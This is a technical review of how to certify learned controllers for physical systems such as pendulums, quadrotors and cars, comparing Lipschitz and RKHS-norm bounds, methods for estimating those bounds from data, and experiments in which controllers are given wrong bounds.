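The 275-parameter problem is to verify whether a learned controller stabilises a model of a quadrotor, using a Lyapunov function as the certificate. The model is a small network trained to approximate the equations of a quadrotor moving in two dimensions. A successful proof covers every state of this network in the stated region, but it does not cover a real aircraft.

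Wang and colleagues' spacecraft example has the same limit. A network with two layers of 256 neurons corrects a conventional docking controller, and the analysis bounds how strongly disturbances in thrust affect position and speed. The full semidefinite program gives a factor of 1.15, the paper's intermediate method gives 1.23, and an analysis that uses only the network's Lipschitz bound gives 1.79. All three results assume a linear model of orbital motion, a mass of 12 kg and thrusters within 5% of their nominal strength, so none of them applies if a thruster is 10% below nominal strength.

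When the network models the plant's error, its certified bound covers only the part of the error that it has learned. Huang and colleagues therefore require a separate bound on the remainder. Accurate predictions are not enough to establish that bound, because a small remaining error can still have a steep slope. For example, a ripple only 0.01 high that repeats every 0.006 radians has a slope of about 10. Similarly, a bound computed from a detailed simulator does not cover the difference between the simulator and the plant, even if that difference is small.

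### What a machine-checked proof adds

A proof assistant, such as Rocq or Lean, is a program that checks every step of a formal proof. It would accept the proof for LoSBO whether the plant's true constant is 2 or 4, because the theorem takes L as given. For the pendulum, the proof could instead assume the equation of motion and a rod length of at least 0.9 m, and derive the bound of 10.9 from them.

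Such a check is most useful for long arguments like the one behind SafeMPC, where a human reader could miss an error. It also lets reviewers concentrate on the assumptions. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, used generative AI to help develop a proof in Rocq, then audited the definitions, axioms and main theorem statements, because Rocq cannot check whether these are appropriate.

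Murray studied image classifiers, but the paper exposes an assumption that also matters for controllers. An earlier, formally verified certifier used a Lipschitz bound to prove that small changes to an image could not change the network's answer. Its proof assumed exact arithmetic, but computers round. Murray added a million to every neuron in one layer of a digit-recognition network and cancelled the effect in the next layer. The Lipschitz bound stayed the same, and the certifier approved 9,549 of 10,000 test images. For at least 24 of those, a change within the certified limit altered the answer. Murray found no such failures in the unmodified networks for changes of the usual size, so rounding may often be harmless, but the certifier could not detect when it caused failures.

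A larger L would not fix this, because rounding can change the output by a fixed amount however close two inputs are, so the running program has no finite Lipschitz constant. Murray keeps the bound for exact arithmetic and adds a separate allowance for rounding, much as LoSBO adds E for noise. The Rocq proof covers this method, but Murray ran separate Python code that has no formal proof.

### Which bound an engineer can defend

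Fiedler and colleagues know of no way to derive an RKHS norm bound from realistic knowledge in non-trivial cases. They prefer a Lipschitz bound, L, because it describes a rate of change, which engineers can relate to their plant's sensitivity. Their 2025 paper adds that L can come from physical knowledge or detailed simulation, and that practitioners must judge it case by case. *Information-Theoretic Safe Exploration with Gaussian Processes* (Bottero, Luis and colleagues, 2022) calls the Lipschitz constant "a difficult tuning parameter in practice" and proposes a method that doesn't use it, though the method's guarantee still assumes a bounded RKHS norm.

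For the pendulum's acceleration, L takes one line to derive. The norm depends on the kernel, and 10.9 sin θ has no finite norm on any interval with the squared exponential kernel, which Fiedler and colleagues used in their simulations. No choice of B is therefore valid with that kernel, even though the pendulum is one of the simplest plants in physics. The values of any function in the kernel's space on a short interval determine it everywhere, so a function that matched the sine wave on a short interval would have to match it everywhere. That is impossible because every function in the space approaches zero far away and a sine wave does not.

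A rougher kernel gives a different result. For k(θ, θ′) = exp(−|θ − θ′|) on a full turn from −π to π, the norm satisfies

‖f‖² = ½[f(−π)² + f(π)²] + ½∫(f² + f′²) dθ.

For 10.9 sin θ, this gives a norm of 19.3. An engineer who knows only that the acceleration and its slope never exceed 10.9 can conclude that the norm is at most 29.4. Physical knowledge can therefore give a norm bound, at least with one input and this kernel. With more inputs, the engineer would also need bounds on higher derivatives.

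But the resulting norm limit is of little use. At 0.1 radians from a single noise-free reading, the acceleration can differ from that reading by at most 1.09 under L. The uncertainty σ there is 0.43, so a norm limit of 29.4 gives a band of ±12.5, which is wider than the full range of the acceleration. An engineer who can derive the norm limit this way already has L, which gives a tighter bound.

Bottero and colleagues' complaint is stronger when the engineer is tuning a controller. The unknown function is then the score of a whole run as a function of the controller's settings, and the engineer has to work out how much a small change could grow during the run. Suppose two pendulums start near upright at the same speed but at slightly different angles. If the engineer knows only that L = 10.9, the gap between them could grow by a factor of cosh(√10.9 · t) after t seconds, which is about 370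 after two seconds and 10,000 after three. Two uncontrolled 0.9 m pendulums do separate at this rate while they stay close to upright. A good controller would keep them together, but L cannot show this. It limits the size of the slope but not its sign, which determines whether the force pushes a pendulum back or further away.

A bound on the score derived from L alone would therefore be valid but far too large to let the safe set grow. In one of their SafeOpt simulations, Fiedler and colleagues computed the slope of the test function on a fine grid and added 10% to the largest value. An engineer with a real pendulum can't do this because the function is unknown.

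## Estimating a bound from samples

An engineer with no formula for the plant has to estimate the bound from measurements. Measurements alone never establish an upper limit, so every estimation method replaces the assumed bound with another assumption. This helps only if the engineer has better grounds for the new assumption than for the assumed bound.

### The largest slope in the data

The simplest estimate of the Lipschitz constant is the largest slope between any two samples. Without noise, this estimate can't exceed the true constant, but it may be too low because the data contain only some of the pairs of points in the region.

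The largest slope among randomly sampled pairs can be only slightly below the true maximum. For a pendulum whose acceleration is 10.9 sin θ, the largest slope among 100 random pairs of angles from a full turn is on average about 1.4% too low, and doubling the number of pairs halves the gap. The gap shrinks much more slowly with more variables. For a smooth function of six variables that is steepest at a single interior point, halving the gap takes about 360 times as many random pairs. A pair's slope is close to the maximum only if the pair lies near that point, its two members are close together and the line between them runs in the steepest direction, which rarely happens by chance.

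Noise can make the estimate far too high instead. On a flat function, two readings taken at inputs 0.001 apart, with errors of 0.1 in opposite directions, give an estimated slope of 200.

A common remedy for the shortfall is to multiply the largest slope by a safety factor. A factor of 1.1 would nearly always be enough in the pendulum example, but no fixed factor is enough for a function whose steep part lies between the samples. In *Safe Approximate Dynamic Programming Via Kernelized Lipschitz Estimation*, Chakrabarty, Jha and colleagues (2019) call one standard family of such overestimates "provably unreliable". Huang and colleagues prove that the predictions of Lipschitz interpolation still converge when L is estimated from the data instead of known. With a finite number of samples, however, the worst-case limits still require an L at least as large as the true one.

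### Extrapolating from the largest slopes

Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, offers a way to estimate how far the largest observed slope falls short. Knuth, Chou and colleagues (2020), in *Planning with Learned Dynamics*, used it to plan safe paths for robots whose motion a neural network had learned. They needed a Lipschitz bound L on the model error, because the error at an unvisited point is at most

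ε = L·b + e,

where b is the greatest distance from any point in the region to the nearest training point, and e is the largest error at a training point. In their one-dimensional illustration, L is 0.192, b is 0.363 and e is 0.116, so ε is 0.186. If the true L were twice as large, the error could reach 0.256.

Their algorithm estimates L as follows:

1. Draw a batch of random pairs of points, compute the slope of the model error for each pair and keep the largest.
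2. Repeat this for many batches to get a list of maxima.
3. Fit a reverse Weibull distribution to the list. This family of distributions has a finite upper end, and the fitted upper end is the provisional estimate of L.
4. Run a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between the fitted distribution and the observed one. If the test rejects the fit at the 5% level, return no estimate.
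5. Otherwise add a margin, which is the standard error of the fitted upper end times a factor that depends on the desired probability ρ. For ρ = 0.975, the factor is 1.96.

The method relies on a theorem about the maximum of a batch of samples as the batch grows. If the distribution of the rescaled maximum converges, its limit must belong to one of three families, and only the reverse Weibull has a finite upper endpoint.

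Knuth and colleagues tested the method in simulation with ρ = 0.975. For each plan, they assumed that the robot would stay within ε of the planned path.

| Simulated system | Samples used to estimate L | Fitted upper end | Margin | ε | Worst tracking error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-dimensional example | 1,000 | 0.117 | 0.0007 | 0.215 | 0.199 |
| Quadrotor, six state variables | 1,000,000 | 0.205 | 0.011 | 0.134 | about 0.01 |
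| Seven-joint arm, no obstacles | 275 | 0.087 | 0.001 | 0.111 | 0.038 |
| Seven-joint arm, obstacles | 1,696 | 0.156 | 0.010 | 0.111 | 0.107 |

The quadrotor avoided every obstacle on 500 planned paths, and so did the arm on 20. A planner that used the same kind of learned model without checking ε hit obstacles with both robots. The results support the approach as a whole, but they do not confirm that the estimates of L are right, because the tracking error can stay below ε even when an estimate is too low.

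The probability ρ rests on a theorem about the limit of infinitely large batches, which gives no error for a batch of, say, 100 pairs. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test doesn't provide that error either, since passing it means only that the maxima did not clearly contradict the fit. The test is also too easy to pass, because its usual threshold assumes a distribution chosen in advance, whereas the algorithm fits the distribution to the same maxima it uses for the test.

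The margin accounts for uncertainty in the fitted curve but not for places that no sample reached. Suppose the model error has a slope of at most 0.1 except on a narrow spike occupying one part in 100,000 of the region. With 275 samples, the chance that any of them lands on the spike is about 0.3%. If none does, the maxima all come from the rest of the region, so the fit can be excellent and the margin tiny however steep the spike is.

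The planner also needs Lipschitz constants for two parts of the learned model, and Knuth and colleagues estimated these in the same way. If the three estimates are independent and each is high enough with probability ρ, all three are high enough with probability ρ³, or about 93% for ρ = 0.975. For the quadrotor and the arm, one of the two parts returned the current state, so its constant is exactly 1 and the probability rises to about 95%. The 2020 text nevertheless gives ρ as the probability of safety. Knuth and colleagues later amended the journal article in a one-page notice, *Correction to “Planning With Learned Dynamics”* (2022).

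The method also assumes that the plant is deterministic and the samples are independent. With noise, the same input can give two different outputs, which makes the slope between them infinite. The data for the arm came from an expert's trajectories and random variations around them, and successive points on a trajectory are not obviously independent.

Chou, Ozay and Berenson (2021) reuse the idea in *Model Error Propagation via Learned Contraction Metrics for Safe Feedback Motion Planning* to estimate a constant for the model error that is valid with a given probability. *Data-Driven Abstraction-Based Control Synthesis* (2022) also reuses it, fitting a separate reverse Weibull distribution for each control input.

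Chakrabarty and colleagues use all the slopes instead of only the batch maxima. They smooth the observed slopes into a continuous density, using kernel density estimation, and take L as the highest slope at which the density is still above a small threshold. The method works on archived data, so it needs no new experiments. It mainly assumes that the function reaches its steepest slope somewhere within the region spanned by the data. Their example is 1.5 sin q, which is steepest at q = 0, so the data must span zero. Spanning zero does not guarantee a good estimate when there are few samples. For example, readings at −π, 0 and π span zero, but every slope between them is zero. The user also has to choose the threshold and the amount of smoothing, both of which affect the estimate.

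### Random functions that fit the data

*Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues, 2025) proposes a variant of SafeOpt that estimates B, the bound on the RKHS norm, from the trials so far. Before each trial, the algorithm generates 1,000 random functions that agree with the readings up to noise. Each function is a weighted sum of several hundred copies of the kernel, centred at different settings. The algorithm chooses some of the weights to match the readings and draws the rest at random between −1 and 1. It can compute each function's norm exactly.

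The algorithm then sorts the 1,000 norms, discards some of the largest and takes the next largest as B. The number it may discard depends on γ, the accepted chance that B is too small, and κ, the accepted chance that the random draws were misleading. The experiments use γ = 0.1 and κ = 0.01, which allow it to discard 78. If more than 10% of all functions generated this way had norms above B, the chance of seeing 78 or fewer such functions in 1,000 draws would be below 1%. A neural network also predicts the norm as an extra precaution, but the guarantee does not depend on it.

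This B replaces both of SafeOpt's assumed numbers. It sets the width of the confidence band and limits the step to untried settings, because a function with norm at most B can change between two settings by at most B times a distance that the kernel defines. Tokmak and colleagues prove that all trials are safe with probability at least (1 − γ)(1 − δ), where δ is again the probability allowed for unlucky noise. With δ = 0.01, this lower bound is 89%.

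The proof needs a new assumption, Assumption 2. At every trial, given the data so far, the norm of the true function must come from the same probability distribution as the norms of the random functions. The readings give only a lower limit on the norm, and the method in effect fills in what they leave undetermined by drawing from a distribution the programmer chose.

Tokmak and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has access to the distribution the true function is drawn from, so their approach amounts to placing a prior on it. If the prior is wrong, γ loses its meaning. With 500 terms and weights between −1 and 1, the norm could reach 500, but random weights largely cancel out, and a typical norm before any readings is only about 13. A true function with a norm of 50 whose sharp features lie away from the readings would have a larger norm than practically all of the 1,000 draws. The algorithm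 would then set B far too low, and drawing more functions from the same distribution would not help.

The step from one trial to all trials also looks weak. At each trial, the proof takes the smaller of the old and new estimates, which is too small if either one is. A 10% risk at each trial could therefore accumulate over a run, and the paper's argument does not account for this. The pseudocode instead keeps the larger estimate, which would prevent the accumulation, but it starts from infinity, so the estimate would stay infinite and be unusable.

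In simulation, Tokmak and colleagues applied the estimator to 200 functions with known norms between 1 and 10. It underestimated the norm in two cases (1%), well within the 10% that γ allows. But the test functions were themselves random sums of kernels, and all had norms below the typical value of 13, so the test provides little evidence about functions that violate Assumption 2. On another artificial function, with a norm of 5, the method found the optimum safely, whereas SafeOpt was unsafe with an assumed norm of 1 and too cautious with 25.

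They also tried six simulated control tasks, including landing a spacecraft and running with a four-legged robot. They trained a policy for each task, then changed the simulated conditions (for example, by adding wind) and let the algorithm adjust up to eight numbers in the policy. It improved performance on all six tasks without breaking a constraint. For these tasks, the algorithm estimated a separate norm for each small cube around the settings already tried. A function that is rough in one place may be smooth elsewhere, so a local norm allows larger steps there.

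The hardware experiment used a Furuta pendulum, in which a motor swings a horizontal arm to balance a rod hinged at its end. The algorithm tuned two numbers in the balancing controller, starting from one setting known to be safe. All 30 trials in the run were safe, and the controller improved significantly. This shows that the method can find better settings on a real machine, but one run is weak evidence for an 89% guarantee, since a method that failed in half of all runs would still have a 50% chance of completing one safely. The experiment also could not test the estimate of B, because nobody knows the true norm for the real pendulum.

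### Following the norm on denser grids

Wenzel and colleagues estimate the norm of the true function f without using random functions. The norm of the interpolant s rises towards the norm of f as data points are added, and they predict the limit of that rise. They assume that f is somewhat smoother than membership in the kernel's space requires, and prove that the norm of f − s then shrinks at least as fast as a power of h, the greatest distance from any point in the region to the nearest data point.

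Algorithm 1 estimates the norm itself. It measures the function on a series of denser grids, computes ‖s‖² for each grid and fits the curve

‖s‖² ≈ c − c′·h^β.

As h approaches zero, the curve approaches c, so the estimate of the true norm is √c.

Algorithm 2 is meant to give an upper bound. Each grid contains the one before it, and the algorithm computes the norm of the change from each interpolant to the next. It fits a power of h to these norms to predict the size of all later changes. Because successive changes are orthogonal, their squared norms add up. If h shrinks by a constant factor from grid to grid, the predicted squares form a geometric series with a finite sum. The algorithm adds this sum to the squared norm of the first interpolant and takes the square root.

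Wenzel and colleagues tested both algorithms on functions of one variable whose norms they could calculate, using up to 513 points and three kernels. Where the true norm was finite, Algorithm 1 came within about 0.1% of it and Algorithm 2 within about 0.5%. They state that Algorithm 2 always gave an upper bound, but for sin(2πx) and the roughest kernel, its estimate was 4.49873, slightly below the true norm of 4.49880. The difference is negligible in practice, but it shows that Algorithm 2 gives an estimate rather than a proven bound.

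Much larger errors are possible because the theorem concerns the eventual rate at which the norm converges, which a finite series of grids may not have reached. On the interval from −1 to 1, 513 evenly spaced points are about 0.004 apart. Suppose sin(2πx) also had a triangular bump 0.1 high that fitted exactly between two neighbouring points. With the roughest kernel, the true norm would be about 5.04, but every reading would stay the same, so both algorithms would still return 4.50. The bump does not violate the smoothness assumption, and a fine enough grid would reveal it. Wenzel and colleagues call their algorithms "to some extent heuristic" for this reason.

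The algorithms need noise-free readings and safe access to every grid point. These conditions are realistic when the function is a computation. In the paper's control example, the function is a model predictive controller that runs a chemical reactor by solving an optimisation problem at every step. Wenzel and colleagues want to replace it with a faster approximation and need to know how far the two can differ. They can evaluate the original controller anywhere without running a reactor. Algorithm 1 estimated the controller's norm at 45.96. Wenzel and colleagues used this figure to calculate error limits for an approximation built from 50 random points, then checked the limits on a 100 × 100 grid and found no violation.

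The check supports the error limits, but a norm somewhat below the true one might also have passed. The result also concerns only the gap between two controllers, so the guarantee still depends on the original controller having a correct model of the reactor. The authors write in their abstract that they remove "a major obstacle" to deploying learning-based control, but so far this applies only to functions that a computer can evaluate exactly and that have few enough inputs for a dense grid.

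### When collecting the samples is unsafe

Estimating a bound on the plant itself requires samples from running the plant. The engineer uses the bound to determine which states and settings are safe, but estimating it for the whole region requires samples from the whole region, including the parts that may be unsafe.

Knuth and colleagues used nine million transitions to train a model of a simulated quadrotor and another million to estimate L. Each transition lasts a tenth of a second, so a real aircraft would need more than eleven days of continuous flight to collect as many. It would also have to start each transition from a random position and tilt, then apply a random input, without hitting anything.

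Engineers can collect samples safely in a simulator, but the resulting estimate doesn't account for differences between the simulator and the plant. Using archived plant data avoids new risks, but a plant under careful manual or conventional control has rarely been near its limits, so the archive has the least data near those limits, where the bound matters most.

A third option is to claim safety only where samples exist. Knuth and colleagues do this by keeping every plan inside a trusted region around the training data. An engineer could collect the data under a conventional controller with wide safety margins, estimate L for that region alone and restrict the learning controller to it. This removes much of the circularity, but the controller can no longer improve by exploring untested states outside the region.

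SafeOpt and its variants try untested settings, and they judge the next setting from data on settings that were safe. Tokmak and colleagues give an example of how misleading those data can be. Suppose a plant's distance from its target is multiplied by a at every step, where a depends on the controller's settings. If the plant starts at distance 1 and a is 0.9999, the distance after 100,000 steps is about 0.00005. If a is 1.0001, it is about 22,000. The slope of the final distance with respect to a is at most about 4.5 for values up to 0.9999, but it averages about 110 million between 0.9999 and 1.0001. Even an engineer who sampled every safe value up to 0.9999 would see no sign of this steep increase.

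Tokmak and colleagues use such cases to argue for local norms, since a rough unsafe area need not slow exploration of a smooth safe one. This reasoning is sensible well inside the safe area, but at its edge the local cube includes untried settings, and the estimate for those comes from Assumption 2.

The choice of method therefore depends on which samples the engineer can safely collect and which new assumption they can defend.

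| Method | Assumption removed | Assumption added | Data needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest observed slope, with a safety factor | Known L | The samples come close enough to the steepest place for the factor to cover the shortfall | Readings with little or no noise across the region |
| Reverse Weibull fit (Knuth and colleagues) | Known L for the model error | Batches are large enough for the limit theorem to apply, and the plant is deterministic | Independent random samples across the region; 275 to 1,000,000 in the tests |
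| Density of slopes (Chakrabarty and colleagues) | Known L | The function is as steep within the region spanned by the data as anywhere else, and the observed slopes show it | Archived states, inputs and next states |
| Random functions (Tokmak and colleagues) | Known B, and known L for the step to new settings | The true norm comes from the same distribution as the norms of the random functions | One setting known to be safe, then noisy readings from each trial |
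| Convergence on denser grids (Wenzel and colleagues) | Known B | The function is smoother than the kernel requires, and the grids are dense enough to show the final rate of convergence | Noise-free values on dense grids; up to 513 points for one input and 6,561 for two in the tests |

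## Experiments that give the controller a wrong bound

Every method of obtaining a bound rests on some assumption, so an engineer needs to know how much harm a wrong bound does. The direct test is to give a controller a wrong bound on purpose and count the failures. This requires knowing the correct value, and nobody knows the RKHS norm of a real plant, so the main experiments use artificial functions and simulated vehicles.

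### How often the customary band misses

Fiedler and colleagues built each test function by adding randomly weighted building blocks of the squared exponential kernel's function space, then scaled it to a norm of exactly 10. The functions take one input between 0 and 1. The kernel's length scale, the distance over which values stay similar, is about 0.14, so a function can rise and fall several times over that range.

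Their first experiment tested the confidence band without running SafeOpt. For each of 100 functions, they generated 10,000 data sets of 100 randomly placed readings, with normally distributed noise of variance 0.01 (a typical error of 0.1). They fitted a Gaussian process with the correct kernel and noise level to each data set, and drew the band with the customary β = 2. On average, a function left the band somewhere on a fine grid in 2,727 of its 10,000 data sets.

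The standard deviation was 3,882, larger than the average. For counts between 0 and 10,000 with this average, the largest possible standard deviation is about 4,450, which occurs only if the band always fails for some functions and never fails for the rest. The actual functions must have come fairly close to that pattern, with the band failing rarely for most and nearly always for others. The misses therefore depend much more on the function than on the noise. An engineer has only one function and does not know which kind it is, and repeating the measurements would not help much if the band nearly always fails for that function.

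### How often SafeOpt breaks the constraint

A miss is harmless if the function rises above the band, or falls below it at a setting SafeOpt never tries. Fiedler and colleagues therefore ran SafeOpt itself 10,000 times on one function, starting from random safe settings. They set the safety threshold slightly below the function's average value, so a substantial part of the range was unsafe. They also gave SafeOpt a valid Lipschitz bound, so only the width of the band could be wrong. A run counted as a failure if any trial broke the constraint.

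Setting β to 2 produced 2,862 failed runs. Fiedler and colleagues then used their version, Real-β-SafeOpt, which calculates β from an assumed norm B and a failure probability δ, here 1%. No run failed when B was the correct norm of 10, but 1,338 runs failed when B was 2.5, although δ = 1% allows only about 100 failures.

These differences come from the width of the band. The calculated β is always larger than B, so with the correct norm the band is more than five times as wide as the customary one for the same data. Zero failures in 10,000 runs suggest a true failure rate below about 0.03%, far less than the 1% that δ allows. The correct band is therefore wider than it needs to be, which can hide a moderate error in B.

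Fiedler and colleagues chose the function in these runs because it showed significant violations. They argue that this is appropriate because the guarantee must hold for every function that meets the assumptions. The argument is sound, since one counterexample refutes such a guarantee and 1,338 failures are far too many to blame on chance. But the rates of 29% and 13% describe the worst of 100 functions. The average failure rate over all 100 was 3.95% with β = 2 and 0.859% with B = 2.5.

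The second average is below the 1% that δ allows, even though B was four times too small. If an engineer tuned 100 different plants with this wrong bound and pooled the failures, the overall rate would appear to confirm the guarantee, even if one plant failed 13 times as often as the guarantee permits.

Fiedler and colleagues also chose the size of the error. Their results give a failure rate for a B that is four times too small, but no experiment of this kind can measure how often engineers make such a mistake. The rates would change with the threshold, the number of inputs and how the functions are generated. Their 2025 summary reuses the same results, so it adds no independent confirmation.

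### What too large a bound costs

An engineer who knew only that the norm was around 10 might enter 20 to be safe. Fiedler and colleagues also tested this choice.

| Algorithm and setting | Runs that never started exploring | Runs with a violation, average | Runs with a violation, worst function | Final performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeOpt, β = 2 | 1.93% | 3.95% | 28.62% | 88.75% |
| Real-β-SafeOpt, B = 2.5 (too small) | 3.16% | 0.859% | 13.38% | 88.76% |
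| Real-β-SafeOpt, B = 10 (correct) | 30.40% | 0 | 0 | 82.45% |
| Real-β-SafeOpt, B = 20 (too large) | 68.34% | 0 | 0 | 76.69% |
| LoSBO, valid Lipschitz bound | 0.018% | 0 | 0 | 90.90% |

More than two thirds of the runs never started exploring with twice the correct norm, and almost a third never started with the correct norm. With this kernel and noise level, the uncertainty σ at the tried setting is about 0.1 after one reading. The norm term in β alone then puts the lower edge of the band 1.0 below the prediction if B is 10, and 2.0 below it if B is 20. If the first setting's performance is closer to the threshold than that, no neighbouring setting qualifies as safe until repeated readings have reduced σ.

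Final performance is the height above the threshold at the setting the algorithm believes is best, as a percentage of the greatest height available. It stays fairly high at B = 20, probably because Fiedler and colleagues started each run on the same safe stretch as the function's maximum, so a run that never moved could still score well. An engineer who starts with a poor controller and gets stuck there would lose more performance.

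The table also shows why implementers are tempted to use β = 2. It gave better final performance than the correct norm, rarely got stuck, and probably caused few or no violations on most functions.

### LoSBO with a valid bound

LoSBO broke no constraint and had the best final performance of the five, even though one of the Real-β-SafeOpt settings used the correct norm, kernel and noise level. Fiedler and colleagues attribute LoSBO's performance to optimism. LoSBO also used β = 2, and its safety does not depend on the band, so an overconfident band could speed up the search without making it unsafe.

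For the same reason, a wrong kernel cannot make LoSBO unsafe. Real-β-SafeOpt, however, broke the constraint in some runs when Fiedler and colleagues gave the Gaussian process a length scale four times too long.

LoSBO received a valid L in every run, so its theorem predicts the zero violations. Fiedler and colleagues also set the noise limit E to twice its true value so that noise would not make a safe setting near the threshold look unsafe, which gave LoSBO some extra margin. They did not test an L that was too small, so the experiment compares LoSBO with a valid L to SafeOpt with a norm bound that may be wrong. Tokmak and colleagues object that L and E are also unknown in practice, and that estimating L is about as hard as estimating the norm.

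LoSBO would probably have little margin for error if L were too small. Uncertainty grows with distance from past trials, and LoSBO tends to choose uncertain settings, so it tends to move as far from those trials as L allows. If L were half the true value, many new trials would fall in the outer part of the range declared safe, where the guarantee is void. An L that is too large shortens every step, and Fiedler and colleagues acknowledge that a very cautious value would inhibit exploration.

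### Tubes that narrow as data accumulate

Huang and colleagues tested wrong bounds in planning, where a certifier must predict a tube around the vehicle's path before it moves. In their first simulation, a point mass moves in a plane, and the nominal model is almost exact at low speed but increasingly wrong above a certain speed. The second uses a six-state bicycle model of a car. Its nominal model assumes that the tyres always grip, but the simulated car turns less than predicted in hard corners.

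Both simulations had two families of plans. One followed a corridor where the certifier had observations of the true vehicle, and the other entered a region where it had none. For the car, entering that region meant making hard turns to the opposite side.

Huang and colleagues compared their certifier with several methods that derive an error margin from data. The simplest, global calibration, fits one margin to all the observations and applies it everywhere. For the point mass, it certified every plan outside the data, but none of its tubes contained the true path, and half of the certified plans were unsafe.

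The car experiments used from 25 to 400 observations, and the results are averages over ten random seeds. Coverage in the table is the share of completed tubes that contained the true path, for plans outside the data. The certified share is the proportion of safe plans inside the corridor that received a certificate.

| Method | Coverage outside the data, 25 observations | Coverage, 400 observations | Certified share inside the data, 25 observations | Certified share, 400 observations |
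|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global calibration | 42.2% | 4.5% | 6.6% | 98.0% |
| A separate margin for each region | 42.2% | 90.2% | 6.6% | 7.0% |
| Gaussian process band, ±2σ | 6.5% | 1.5% | 96.4% | 100% |
| Gaussian process band, ±3σ | 21.6% | 10.2% | 93.0% | 100% |
| Earlier Lipschitz-based method | 100% | 100% | 0 | 0 |
| Huang and colleagues' certifier, valid L | 100% | 100% | 49.0% | 98.3% |

Global calibration became less reliable outside the data as observations accumulated. The new observations all came from regions already sampled, so they narrowed the margin without adding information about turns to the other side. Inside the corridor, the method appeared to improve because the share of safe plans it certified rose from 6.6% to 98.0%. An engineer who tested it only where data existed would have concluded that more data had fixed it. The ±2σ band, which uses the same multiplier as the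 usual SafeOpt band, covered even fewer of the paths outside the data.

Huang and colleagues' own certifier had 100% coverage, but coverage excludes plans that left the region where L applied before the tube was complete. With 400 observations, these made up 94.7% of the plans outside the data. The certifier completed a tube for the other 5.3% but did not certify those plans because it could not rule out a collision. It therefore rejected every plan outside the data, and it relied on a valid L to do so.

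### A Lipschitz bound 32 times too small

Huang and colleagues then gave their certifier an L that was too small. They used a model error that is flat at every observed point and rises only beyond the speeds in the data, so three published methods for estimating L from observed slopes returned zero. One was the slope estimator from Knuth and colleagues' method. That method is meant for feedback control, but Huang and colleagues tested only the estimator, on a fixed plan.

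The true Lipschitz constant was 31.7 times the declared one, but the pairwise test found no contradiction. Without measurement noise, the tube was too narrow, the certifier approved the plan, and the simulated path hit the obstacle.

With bounded noise, the same wrong L passed the test again, but this time the certifier rejected the plan. It had widened the tube to allow for noise, and at step 7 the tube was too wide to rule out a collision. The noise allowance happened to compensate for the wrong L, but it also makes the pairwise test easier to pass, so noisy data don't generally protect against a wrong bound.

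Huang and colleagues also halved the declared bound, and the test rejected the halved bound in 9 of 140 conditions (about 6%). Each condition combined a simulated system, a number of observations, a noise setting and a random seed.

The factor of 32 has no special significance, because Huang and colleagues designed the model error to be hard to detect and could have made it steeper beyond the observed speeds without changing any observation. Real model errors may be easier to detect. In a related comparison without observations along the plan's route, the range of wrong bounds that passed the test but gave unsound tubes was about nine times as wide for this kind of error as for a linear one. A linear error has the same slope everywhere, so observations anywhere can reveal it.

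An engineer with a detailed simulator could run a similar experiment on their own controller. They would calculate the simulator's steepest slope, give the controller a half, a quarter and an eighth of that value in turn as its bound, and record when the first violations occur and whether the pairwise test rejects the bound before then. This would show how large an error the controller tolerates on the simulator, though it may tolerate less on the real plant.

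### When a generous bound is cheap

Overestimating L degraded Huang and colleagues' certifier much less than overestimating the norm degraded SafeOpt. They calculated L for the car over wider and wider ranges of its design parameters. With a range of ±5%, L was about 1.2 times as large as necessary, and the certifier approved 99.3% of the safe plans in the corridor. With ±20%, L was 2.8 times as large as necessary, and the certifier still approved 87.0%.

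The difference is probably due to how far each controller goes from its data. L multiplies the distance from a plan to the nearest observations, and with 400 observations in the corridor that distance is short. SafeOpt starts from a single setting and has to reach settings it has never tried. A generous bound therefore limits a controller less when it stays near its data than when it has to explore.

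The form of the bound mattered more than its size. Huang and colleagues normally declare a separate limit for the effect of each state variable and input on each coordinate of the error. The car's error affects only its heading and depends only on speed and steering angle, so nearly all of these limits are zero. When they replaced the separate limits with a single number, the predicted sets grew so quickly that they left the permitted region under every plan, and the certifier approved none.

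Better-placed data can also reduce the number of safe plans that a cautious certifier rejects. In a test with plans from a learned policy, the certifier approved 69.5% of the safe plans when the 400 observations lay on a fixed grid. With the same L, it approved 97.1% when the 400 observations lay along the routes that the policy tends to take.

### Tuning a car with bounds from expert judgement

Menn, Pelizzari and colleagues (2025), in *Lipschitz Safe Bayesian Optimization for Automotive Control*, extended LoSBO to several constraints and used it to tune the steering controller of a self-driving car. The car had to stay within 2 metres of its planned path. Its yaw rate, or how fast it turns about its vertical axis, had to stay below 0.2 radians per second after a simulated disturbance. Each constraint needed its own Lipschitz bound, which Menn and colleagues obtained from a grid of simulated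 settings, further simulation results and expert judgement.

They did not deliberately set a wrong bound, but a test the size of theirs can easily miss one. In 100 simulated runs per experiment, their algorithm never broke a constraint, and neither did SafeOpt-MC, a version of SafeOpt for several constraints, although its safety depends on the choice of kernel and other settings. At the average failure rate that Fiedler and colleagues measured with a norm four times too small, 100 runs would all succeed about 42% of the time.

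The bound also determined how quickly tuning could proceed. In the simulation, each controller setting was scaled to run from 0 to 1, the bound for yaw rate was 3, and the noise limit was 0.1. Even from a perfect reading, the safe set could extend by at most a thirtieth of a setting's range at a time. On the real car, Menn and colleagues used a bound of 1.5, which doubles that distance for the same noise limit. Two tuning experiments on the car, of 15 and 13 iterations, improved performance by 70% and 28% respectively. Neither had a violation, but nobody knows whether 1.5 was a valid bound for the car.

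In the car experiment, unplanned faults in the communication protocol sent false readings to the algorithm, and the team recovered the correct values from the logs only afterwards. Menn and colleagues describe their method as robust to these false readings. But LoSBO's proof covers only readings within the noise limit, and a reading that is much too high near the edge of the safe set could have led the algorithm to treat an unsafe setting as safe.

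## Testing the whole system without relying on the bound

An engineer who cannot defend any value of L or B can run the controller and the plant together many times, count the runs that break a constraint, and infer an upper limit on the failure rate. This inference doesn't use L or B, so it works even for the cart that hits a wall, where no finite L exists. It assumes instead that the test runs are independent and that future runs will resemble them.

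### How many clean runs are enough

Suppose each run breaks a constraint with an unknown probability p. The chance that n independent runs all succeed is (1 − p)^n. The engineer chooses a small number δ, the accepted chance of a misleading result, and rules out every p that would make a clean record less likely than δ. Solving (1 − p)^n = δ for p gives the limit, so after n clean runs the engineer can state with confidence 1 − δ that

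p ≤ 1 − δ^(1/n).

For δ = 0.05 and n = 2,995, the right-hand side is just under 0.001. So if 2,995 independent runs produce no violations, we can conclude with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 0.1%.

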